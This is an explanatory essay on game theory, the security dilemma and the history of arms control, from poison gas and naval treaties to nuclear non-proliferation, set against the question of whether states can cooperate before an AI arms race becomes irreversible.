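# Can humanity learn to solve cooperate-defect problems before a technological arms race becomes irreversible?

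## What is a cooperate-defect problem, and when is an arms race one?

In a cooperate-defect problem, several parties do better if they all hold back (cooperate) than if none does, yet each has a reason not to hold back (defect). Fishing fleets that share a stock of fish face such a problem. States face it over weapons. Two rivals may both be safer and richer without some new weapon but build it anyway, because neither trusts the other to abstain and no authority above them can enforce a promise. The wider question is whether humanity can learn to solve such problems before a race over a powerful technology, currently artificial intelligence (AI), removes choices that no later agreement could restore.

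An arms race is a build-up of military or strategic technology by rivals who are responding to each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis illustrated this with nuclear missiles. Each side's land-based missiles could destroy the other's, so every new missile on one side gave the other a reason to build more. Missiles on submarines can't be used to attack other submarines. If both sides relied only on those, each could decide how many it wanted regardless of how many its rival had, and neither would have a reason to race.

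Whether an arms race is a cooperate-defect problem depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, sorts those rankings into a few standard games.

### Three games

Two states, A and B, must each decide whether to arm without knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher payoffs are better. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

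The hardest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which arming pays best whatever the other side does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 (stable) |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. So A arms in either case, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Trust does not help, because even a state certain that its rival will hold back gains by arming. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had tried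 out on colleagues in early 1950.

Officials reasoned this way long before the game had a name. In 1903 the British army was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Jervis quotes the memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson set out the alternatives. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. Nicholson favoured building the railway. He did not list the outcome in which neither side built, although agreeing not to build could have saved both countries the money.

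The stag hunt is a milder problem. Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In an arms race with this structure, each side does best by matching the other, whether that means holding back or arming. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives these payoffs, and their order matches Jervis's ranking of the outcomes in this kind of arms competition.

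| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 (stable) | 0, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 (stable) |

Both states prefer the same stable outcome, and only doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one half. The threshold rises as misplaced trust becomes more harmful. If a state that holds back alone gets −6 instead of 0, because its rival could then overrun it, A has to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will hold back.

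Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma needs something that changes the payoffs. In a stag hunt, if A visibly holds back first, B does best by holding back too. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, B would instead defect to get the payoff of 5.

In chicken, named after drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves, mutual arming is the worst outcome for both sides. An arms competition resembles chicken if both sides arming would make a ruinous war very likely. The numbers again come from Clifton.

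| Chicken | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 (stable) |
| A arms | 1, −1 (stable) | −10, −10 |

In each of the stable outcomes, one side arms and the other gives way, so each state wants to convince its rival that it will never yield. If both commit to arming, each gets its worst outcome. The game also has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random whether to arm. With these payoffs, each arms one time in ten, and both arm one time in a hundred. Making mutual arming worse for both sides usually encourages restraint, but Jervis points out that if it becomes bad enough, the situation turns into chicken, where the side that makes the more convincing threat can exploit the other.

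With more than two states, a single holdout may leave all the others worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which everyone disarms except one. The holdout can then subjugate the others, who end up worse off than if nobody had disarmed. A free-rider on clean air, by contrast, only enjoys a benefit without contributing to it. This difference helps explain why disarmament is harder to agree on than most shared projects.

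### The security dilemma

A payoff table doesn't show where the payoffs come from. Jervis offered an influential explanation for arms races, which is that many of the steps one state takes to be safe make another less safe. This is called the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever the British intended. Two states that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up arming against each other. Governments that don't understand the dilemma make it worse, because they are sure their own arms are defensive and take a rival's objection as proof that the rival is planning an attack.

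Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Suppose, for example, that defence has the advantage and 50 cents of new forces offsets each extra dollar of the rival's. If state A spends an extra $100 million, state B responds with $50 million, A with $25 million, and total extra spending levels off at about $200 million. If attack has the advantage and offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the responses grow to $120 million, then $144 million, and so on without limit. An advantage for attack also rewards striking first, so waiting for clear evidence in a crisis is dangerous.

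The other variable is whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If the weapons that protect a country are useless for invading its neighbours, a peaceful state can arm without frightening anyone. An aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys, which gives its neighbours time to respond. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
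|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states must arm as aggressors do | The dilemma persists, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| Forces can be told apart | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; its preparation gives warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

Jervis placed most of history in the top right corner and thought Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Nuclear weapons fit the scheme oddly because nobody can defend a city against them, yet the prospect of retaliation discourages attack, much as an advantage for defence would. A system that shields cities therefore counts as offensive, because it would let its owner strike without fear of retaliation.

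Offensive and defensive forces are often difficult to tell apart. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. An advantage for defence can also make peaceful states harder to recognise. Montgomery (2006) argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that it encourages every state to adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Trust may therefore be hard to build in the safest case in the table, even if that case reduces the need for it.

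### How repetition makes restraint possible

Rivals rarely face this choice only once. They set military budgets every year, and a state that cheats now faces its rival's response later. Suppose each state in the prisoner's dilemma above holds back until the other arms, then arms for ever. Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the present one. It reflects both the state's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

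A state that always holds back collects 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A state that cheats collects 5 once and 1 in every round after that, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A state that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one has no reason to cheat. Milder rules can also sustain restraint, such as tit for tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Endless arming on both sides is also stable, however much the states care about the future, because neither gains by holding back alone. Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

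The calculation assumes that the victim notices at once. If the cheating goes unseen for four rounds, the cheater collects 5 four times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *w*⁴ ≥ 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.84. With ten unseen rounds, it must be at least about 0.93. Slow detection therefore undermines restraint even between states whose interests have not changed. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, is valuable because it can speed up detection. Jervis also suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has performed before it risks more.

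But faster reporting does not always help. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that when players can observe each other's actions perfectly, a shorter reporting lag has the same effect as greater patience. When the evidence is imperfect and the players are already patient, a shorter lag reduces the possibilities for cooperation. Imperfect evidence produces false alarms, and letting readings accumulate before acting on them makes false alarms less frequent. This is a good reason not to retaliate over one ambiguous reading, but waiting for more readings helps little against a rival who needs only a few rounds to win.

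Punishment must still be possible when the cheating is discovered. In the example, retaliation pushes the cheater down from 5 to 1. Suppose four unseen rounds have given it such a lead that retaliation only brings it down to 2.5. The required weight then rises to about 0.95. If the cheater can keep 3 or more whatever its victim does, no weight below 1 is enough to deter cheating. Arms controllers call this danger "breakout", where a state leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond.

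People who disagree about whether to race often disagree, underneath, about how large a rival's lead their state could survive. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country would be safe enough even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, so it could wait and see. The programme's advocates thought waiting was too dangerous because a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

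Repetition also stops sustaining cooperation if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for arming in that round, so both arm. Restraint in the round before can't prevent this, so both arm then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. But a government that expects a technology to decide a rivalry permanently may believe it has reached those rounds.

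### When the label misleads

In the games, each state has a single set of preferences, but real states can be divided. In 1930 Japan's civilian leaders accepted a limit on lighter warships over the strong objections of their admirals. Arms industries may welcome a build-up for its own sake, and leaders cannot bind their successors. An agreement that is stable in the game can therefore fail because of a dispute inside one of the states.

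States act on the payoffs they expect, and they can be wrong. In 1914, most of Europe's leaders expected attack to prevail and losses to be low. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have dug in on their own side of the border. Better information would have changed their incentives without changing their weapons, so it can sometimes serve the same purpose as disarmament.

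Wagner went further in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars use them to explain. Clifton, who uses both, concedes that real states hide their strength, negotiate for long periods and watch each other to some extent. A two-by-two table is best used to identify the assumptions behind an argument about an arms race, and it cannot predict how the race will go.

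Some arms races are plain conflicts of interest. An arms race is a cooperate-defect problem only if each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual build-up, and whether the AI race meets this condition is in dispute. If both sides prefer the build-up, game theorists call this deadlock, but even one such state rules out a bargain on mutual restraint. Hitler's Germany, for example, wanted to overturn the European order and needed an army that could do it. The British thought skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and they treated Hitler as the insecure leader of a country with limited grievances. France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, demanding so much security that it fed the hostility it feared.

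## Why would cooperation be the central lesson of the twentieth century?

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to argue that rival states would have to learn to restrain themselves together. They knew from experience how an arms race starts. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, grew out of the fear that Germany would build one first. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and its bomb programme had apparently made less progress. Some of the project's scientists expected the same fear to drive the next race.

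### From banning the bomb to abolishing war

On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered how the United States might protect itself alone. It argued that secrecy would fail because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and the Russians could repeat the American work within a few years. Cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, would almost certainly find some. Building more and better bombs would not protect the country either, because a rival afraid of being outnumbered might strike first without warning. The only effective national defence the committee could think of was to scatter people and factories so thinly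 that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

The committee therefore wanted an international agreement and thought the other powers would too. It believed that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way. In other words, it saw the situation as a stag hunt. It didn't think goodwill would be enough, since no nation could stake its existence on another's signature. It proposed that resident inspectors ration uranium ore at the mines or, if states trusted each other more, that an international body keep account of every pound. It also urged the government to show the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island first, because a country that built the bomb in secret and then dropped it without warning would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the bomb abolished.

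As a fallback, the report advised the government to delay even a demonstration if it thought international control unlikely, so that the United States could lengthen its lead before others joined the race. This advice fits less well with the report's reputation.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already made a similar case to President Roosevelt, in memoranda he later published in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). In July 1944 he warned that any temporary advantage, however great, might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He stressed that the allies should talk before rival programmes were well advanced, because a later offer would look like coercion and no great nation would accept it. By 1950 the United Nations had failed to agree on proposals for international control, including the American Baruch Plan, and Bohr had decided that openness had to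 come first. Governments could judge each other's intentions, he argued, only if they could see each other's science, industry and military preparations. He conceded that this would demand more of closed societies than of open ones, a large concession because the Soviet Union was the country he most needed to persuade.

Albert Einstein came closest to calling cooperation the central lesson. In *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, an interview from June 1946, he said that armies had once given a nation some protection but no longer could. "Today we must abandon competition and secure cooperation," he said, and he wanted all thinking about foreign affairs to start from that principle. He meant far more than arms control. In his 1945 essay *Control of Atomic Bomb*, he had called on the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to hand all their military strength to a world government.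 (According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the essay.) After the Soviet government rejected the idea, Einstein proposed in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) to start without the Soviet Union, while keeping a place open for it and hiding no military secrets from it. He admitted that this would be very dangerous.

In 1945 Einstein thought that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but leave enough people and books to rebuild civilisation. After the hydrogen bomb was developed, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), signed by nine others, warned that a war with such bombs might end the human race. The signatories wrote that "we have to learn to think in a new way" and argued that banning the bombs would not be enough, because neither side would feel bound by a peacetime promise once a war began. Both would start building bombs at once,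 because if only one side did so, it would win. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it recurs in every major war, however much the two sides trusted each other beforehand. The signatories welcomed a ban as a first step that would reduce the fear of surprise attack, but they thought people would have to give up war itself.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and the last survivor of the eleven, turned this into a claim about technology in general. In his 2004 lecture *A World Without War*, he argued that states which had scrapped their nuclear weapons would quickly rebuild them in a serious conflict, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make them. He added that science might also produce new means of mass destruction that were more powerful or easier to obtain, and that engineered diseases already looked possible. As proof that nations can learn, Rotblat pointed to France and Germany, which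 fought each other in two world wars and now settle their disputes by negotiation. The example is encouraging but awkward, because the Allies had first defeated and occupied Germany, and the United States then protected both countries.

Anatol Rapoport, the mathematical psychologist who entered tit for tat in Axelrod's tournaments, noticed that nobody had explained who was supposed to learn the lesson. A city can decide to reduce traffic accidents because its government has rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Humanity has no such rules, so it can't decide anything. A world government would supply them, but Rapoport pointed out in *Can Humanity Eliminate War?* that setting one up takes the collective action that is missing. He contrasted peace research with medicine, where health boards and drug companies stand ready to act when researchers find the cause of a disease.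 Everyone knows that modern war requires weapons, but no one has both the power and the will to get rid of them. Rapoport could only hope that awareness of a common danger would make humanity able to act.

### Robert Wright's version

The American journalist Robert Wright now hopes that AI will have this effect. His earlier book *Nonzero* (1999) gave an optimistic account of evolution. In the critic George Scialabba's (2026) summary, evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and complexity favours strategies from which all sides can gain. *The God Test* (2026) adds a deadline to this account.

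Wright made the political argument in a conversation with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). If AI helps someone abroad make a biological weapon, or if a hacking program copies itself across borders, no national policy can keep a country safe. Each government would need to know that certain AI systems are not being developed elsewhere, and Wright expects this to be harder to check than nuclear arms were. A race makes the situation less stable, because a state that is slightly behind and believes the winner will dominate permanently has a reason to attack first.

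Wright doubts that a few formal agreements will be enough. He thinks countries will also need what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge of each other that comes from being fully engaged and on good terms. This is close to Bohr's open world, and it faces the same difficulty with governments that prefer to stay closed. Wright thinks the deepest obstacle is psychological, because people judge their rivals more harshly than themselves. His remedy is cognitive empathy, which means understanding an adversary's view without having to agree with it. He meditates to develop this empathy and recommends the practice.

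Wright thinks some form of global coordination is coming in any case. The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* quotes his book on the choice between building it gradually through cooperation and assembling it hastily in a crisis. Einstein offered nearly the same choice in 1947, when he predicted that world government would either come by agreement or be imposed by whoever won the next war.

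A reviewer in The New Republic called much of Wright's evolutionary story "hokum", objecting that evolution has no direction, since bacteria and worms are still here and many complex animals have died out. This damages *Nonzero* more than the case for governing AI, which needs only a shared danger that borders don't stop. The reviewer's other objection, that eighty years of nuclear threat have made people neither wiser nor more cooperative, is harder to answer. Scialabba agrees with Wright but shares this worry, because the case for nuclear disarmament was just as clear sixty years ago and the case for cutting greenhouse gases has been clear for thirty. The superpowers did sign treaties that limited their arsenals, so The New Republic's verdict is too sweeping, but Rapoport's hope that fear would make humanity able to act has not come true.

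Rozenshtein suggested to Wright that even the Americans most hostile to China would like to cooperate if they could, so what matters is whether any institution can make cooperation safe. Wright replied by returning to the subject of changing attitudes. In *Book review*, the blogger Bayesian Investor found that underwhelming and wished for more detail on policy, but also thought a common threat might bring people together. Empathy could help in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is doubt about whether others will cooperate, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

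### The argument, premise by premise

These writers differ over world government and over human nature, but a common argument runs through their work.

1. Technology keeps raising the damage that rivals can do to each other.
2. Rivalry pushes each state to build what it fears the others will build.
3. No state can make itself safe alone, either by abstaining or by arming.
4. Survival therefore depends on states restraining themselves together, and they can learn to do this.
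5. They have to learn it before the most dangerous technology arrives, because a failure then may leave no second chance.

Nuclear weapons quickly became far more destructive. Franck and colleagues expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years. The one dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that size, and by 1955 the manifesto cited reports of bombs 2,500 times as powerful as Hiroshima's. The claim that destructive power will keep growing is a forecast. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) believes that science will probably one day yield "recipes for ruin", cheap methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. He acknowledges that this belief rests on intuitions that people trained in other fields often don't share. If he is right, an agreement between states will also have to control what people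 inside those states can do.

History also supports the claim that rivalry pushes states to build weapons. Bohr recalled that the fear of being left behind had driven secret atomic research in several countries. Competition can also force change without weapons or governments. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming, which spread because farming peoples could feed larger populations and so tended to win fights over land. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change. But states can resist competitive pressure, as shown by the many that could have built nuclear weapons and have not.

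Whether a state can make itself safe alone is partly a question of fact and partly a judgement about how much risk it should bear. Einstein saw no prospect of a defence against atomic bombs, and no country has yet built one that would stop a large missile attack. But this is a fact about one weapon. Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. The last would let a community ignore what its rivals were doing, without needing their agreement. So the premise that no state can make itself safe alone has to be argued separately for each technology, and the history of the bomb can't settle it for AI.

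The belief that states can learn restraint in time is the least certain part of the argument. In 1955, the year of the manifesto, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote an essay on the same danger, which Nielsen quotes at length. Von Neumann expected no general cure, only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and he thought humans tended to get through such tests after some trouble. On that view, agreements are one useful measure among many, and no single skill decides whether humanity survives. The scientists' own deadlines also passed. Einstein suggested in 1946 that within five years several nations might have the bomb and it would be too late to avoid disaster. Several nations have now had it for more than seventy years without using it on each other. A deadline may still exist, but this history is a reason to ask anyone who announces one exactly what will become impossible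 after it.

### Rival lessons

People also drew other lessons from the two world wars and the Cold War. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of peace, and less than six months later German troops were in Prague. Many concluded that democracies must resist aggressors early. President Harry Truman applied this lesson in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South sixteen days after the date on Bohr's letter. He wrote in his memoirs that he had thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where the democracies' failure to act had encouraged the aggressors to continue.

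The lesson of Munich mostly limits the case for cooperation, because it concerns states that don't want mutual restraint. According to the philosopher David Blitz, Russell and Einstein themselves accepted that war could be justified against an enemy opposed to "life as such". The lesson does contradict Einstein's 1946 claim that nobody can plan for war and peace at the same time, because a government that can't tell what its rival wants has to plan for both. Einstein seems to have seen this, because in 1947 he wrote that the United States must stockpile atomic bombs to deter an attack.

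Winston Churchill posed a more direct challenge in March 1955, four months before the manifesto, when he told the House of Commons that safety might prove to be "the sturdy child of terror". On this view, the great powers stayed at peace because each could destroy the other, so survival didn't depend on agreement. The record gives Churchill some support. Franck and colleagues thought that a nuclear race would probably lead to war and that a larger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack. The superpowers then raced for four decades without fighting each other directly, helped by submarine missiles that a first strike could not reliably destroy.

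Rotblat attributed this largely to luck, and thought that the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had depended on the decision of one man, Nikita Khrushchev. The peace is hard to interpret because eighty years without a failure would be unsurprising even if the yearly risk were ten times higher or lower. If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of eighty years without a failure would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, it would be about 92 per cent. Deterrence also needs an opponent who can be identified and who fears retaliation, and the small groups that worry Nielsen may not meet either condition.

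General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, preferred dominance to either agreement or mutual terror. In October 1945, in a statement that Rotblat quotes, he argued that a truly realistic United States would let no country it didn't fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy any attempt in its early stages. Two months earlier, in *The Bomb and Civilization*, Bertrand Russell (1945) had similarly hoped that a single power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony". Dominance is a real alternative to cooperation for as long as one side can keep its monopoly, but the American monopoly lasted only four years.

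Another lesson is that pacts fail without enforcement. The great powers, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. Japan seized Manchuria three years later, and the League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, could not make it withdraw. The scientists had learned from this failure and saw it as a reason to design better pacts. Franck's committee wanted inspectors because it distrusted signatures, and Einstein complained that people put too much faith in treaties.

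In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the historian E. H. Carr argued that the League's supporters had mistaken the interests of satisfied powers, which benefited from peace, for the interests of everyone. If Carr was right, a rising or resentful state may prefer a race to an agreement that freezes its position, and more trust won't change that preference. This contradicts the Franck committee's belief that every great power wanted a deal. Any proposed limit on a new technology raises the same question of whether every state wants an agreement.

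Finally, some feared world government more than the wars it was meant to prevent. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in 1957 that a single power ruling the whole earth, with no other powers to check it, would be a nightmare of tyranny and the end of political life. Einstein shared the fear but thought another war would be worse. He also thought that rivalry between countries led to tyranny, because a country that sought complete security through arms would need total control over its own people, and a third world war would leave one victor ruling the rest by force. Wright gives the objection more weight than Einstein did. A totalitarian world state would have no competitors, so he wants global governance to be as decentralised as possible and to go no further than the technology requires.

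Arendt's argument is a strong objection to a world state, but it only limits how an agreement between independent states can be enforced. How much enforcement such an agreement needs depends on the technology. Einstein's world government would have commanded its members' armed forces, intervened inside countries and forbidden members to leave. Franck's committee thought it might be possible to control the atomic bomb by posting inspectors at uranium mines. If a dangerous technology has no bottleneck like uranium mining, any agreement to limit it will need more intrusive powers, and Arendt's objection will be harder to answer.

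## Which dangerous technologies have states managed to restrain?

States were trying to restrain weapons long before the atomic bomb. Some agreements have banned the use of a weapon but let armies keep it, others have capped its numbers, and a few have required states to destroy every one they own. States have rarely tried to limit research, so they can comply fully with a treaty and still be able to build the weapon again.

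### Poison gas

In 1899 the European powers met at The Hague and declared that they would not fire projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. The declaration covered only use in war and only one way of delivering gas, so states remained free to study, make and store it. Other declarations at the same conference banned expanding bullets and, for five years, bombs dropped from balloons.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how the ban on gas failed in the first year of the First World War. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect. Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant at British troops that October, and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915, but the cold turned the tear gas to liquid. Then, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the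 wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. The gas injured or killed about 6,000 French troops. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered projectiles and it had used canisters, although it had already fired gas shells twice.

The British released their own chlorine a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas from artillery. By the end of the war, armies had developed 21 toxic agents, and gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead. By contrast, armies have mostly obeyed the rule on expanding bullets in battle ever since.

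On 17 June 1925 states tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which came into force in February 1928 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, yearbook 2022). It closed the loophole by banning any use of poisonous gas in war, and it also banned the use of bacteriological weapons. States could still develop and stockpile both kinds of weapon, as the Arms Control Association points out. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975.

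In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and American planners considered it for an invasion of Japan. Yet armies hardly used it against each other, even as they burned whole cities. Japan used small amounts against China, which had no gas to fire back, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust. States thus held back only against enemies who could retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth think the Geneva Protocol helped by giving both sides a clear line, but don't think it was decisive, since by then every general staff knew that gas would not win the war.

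Some states still used gas after 1945. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it extensively against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, goes much further than the Protocol. It bans developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it requires members to destroy their stocks under inspection. It has 193 members, including all the great powers. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament* counts eight states that possessed chemical weapons and committed to destroying them. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States took twenty-six years to destroy its stock instead of the ten it was given.

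On 7 July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW 2023), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. No other treaty has led rival great powers to destroy so much of a weapon they already owned.

But inspectors can only confirm the destruction of weapons they know about. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Bashar al-Assad's government used gas before and after joining. *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (AFP, in The Malaysian Insight, 2023) names Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria as members suspected of hiding stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed or ratified the convention. The suspicion of hidden stocks has a precedent, because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme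 even as it joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size and total tonnage of the largest warships but banned no weapon. The victors of the First World War signed it to avoid a ruinous building race. For every 100,000 tons that Britain or the United States could have, Japan could have 60,000 and Italy and France 35,000 each. All the leading naval powers took part except Germany, whose navy the Treaty of Versailles already limited.

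The treaty left cruisers, destroyers and submarines without a tonnage limit. A conference in 1927 failed to extend the limits to them, but the London Naval Treaty did so in 1930. A conference of 31 nations in 1932 tried to limit armies as well but reached no agreement.

Japan had long resented its ratio. It walked out of the renewal talks that began in 1935 and let the treaties expire in 1936. Britain, France and the United States agreed new limits among themselves, with an escalator clause that would raise the limits if Japan stayed out, but the Second World War ended the attempt. The earlier treaties changed what navies built for 14 years and saved a great deal of money. They failed once one member wanted to expand by force, which fits E. H. Carr's argument about dissatisfied powers.

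### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, mainly limits who may have the bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep theirs in return for promising to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire one but kept the right to civilian nuclear power. China and France did not join until 1992.

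When states negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many people expected 25 to 30 states to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn. Compared with what people feared, this is one of the great successes of arms control.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the treaty explains, because the figure of 25 to 30 was a forecast that nobody can check. Scharre and Lamberth write that the treaty is credited with containing or reversing the nuclear ambitions of Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa. Force also played a part in Syria, where Israel bombed a reactor in 2007, and in Iran, where Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in 2025.

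The Non-Proliferation Treaty did much less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. Other agreements restricted some of those states' weapons and tests, such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but none led a great power to give up its nuclear weapons.

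### Blinding lasers and ozone

In the early 1990s, laser weapons that could permanently blind soldiers were close to ready for the battlefield. States banned them in 1995, before any army had put one into service. They did so by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive injury. The protocol forbids using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it permits research and "dazzlers", which blind a person for a short time. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol.

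Many armed forces could build a blinding laser, but Scharre and Lamberth report that none has fielded one. They lost little under the ban, because a dazzler can also temporarily incapacitate an enemy soldier.

States have also restrained a civilian technology. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut CFC production and consumption. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* reports that countries have phased out 98 per cent of all ozone-depleting substances.

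The Montreal Protocol has done better than any weapons treaty, but the problem it addressed was also easier. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some scholars call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members wanted much the same thing. Continuing to make CFCs would also have given a country no military lead over its rivals. The protocol shows that every government can join an agreement and act on it, but it is weak evidence about what governments would do in an arms race.

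### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1980 convention also included rules on where armies could lay landmines and how they should mark them. Many armies ignored these rules, and some deliberately laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries. Campaigning groups pressed for a complete ban, and in 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It forbids members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or steps on them. Mines meant for vehicles remain legal. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

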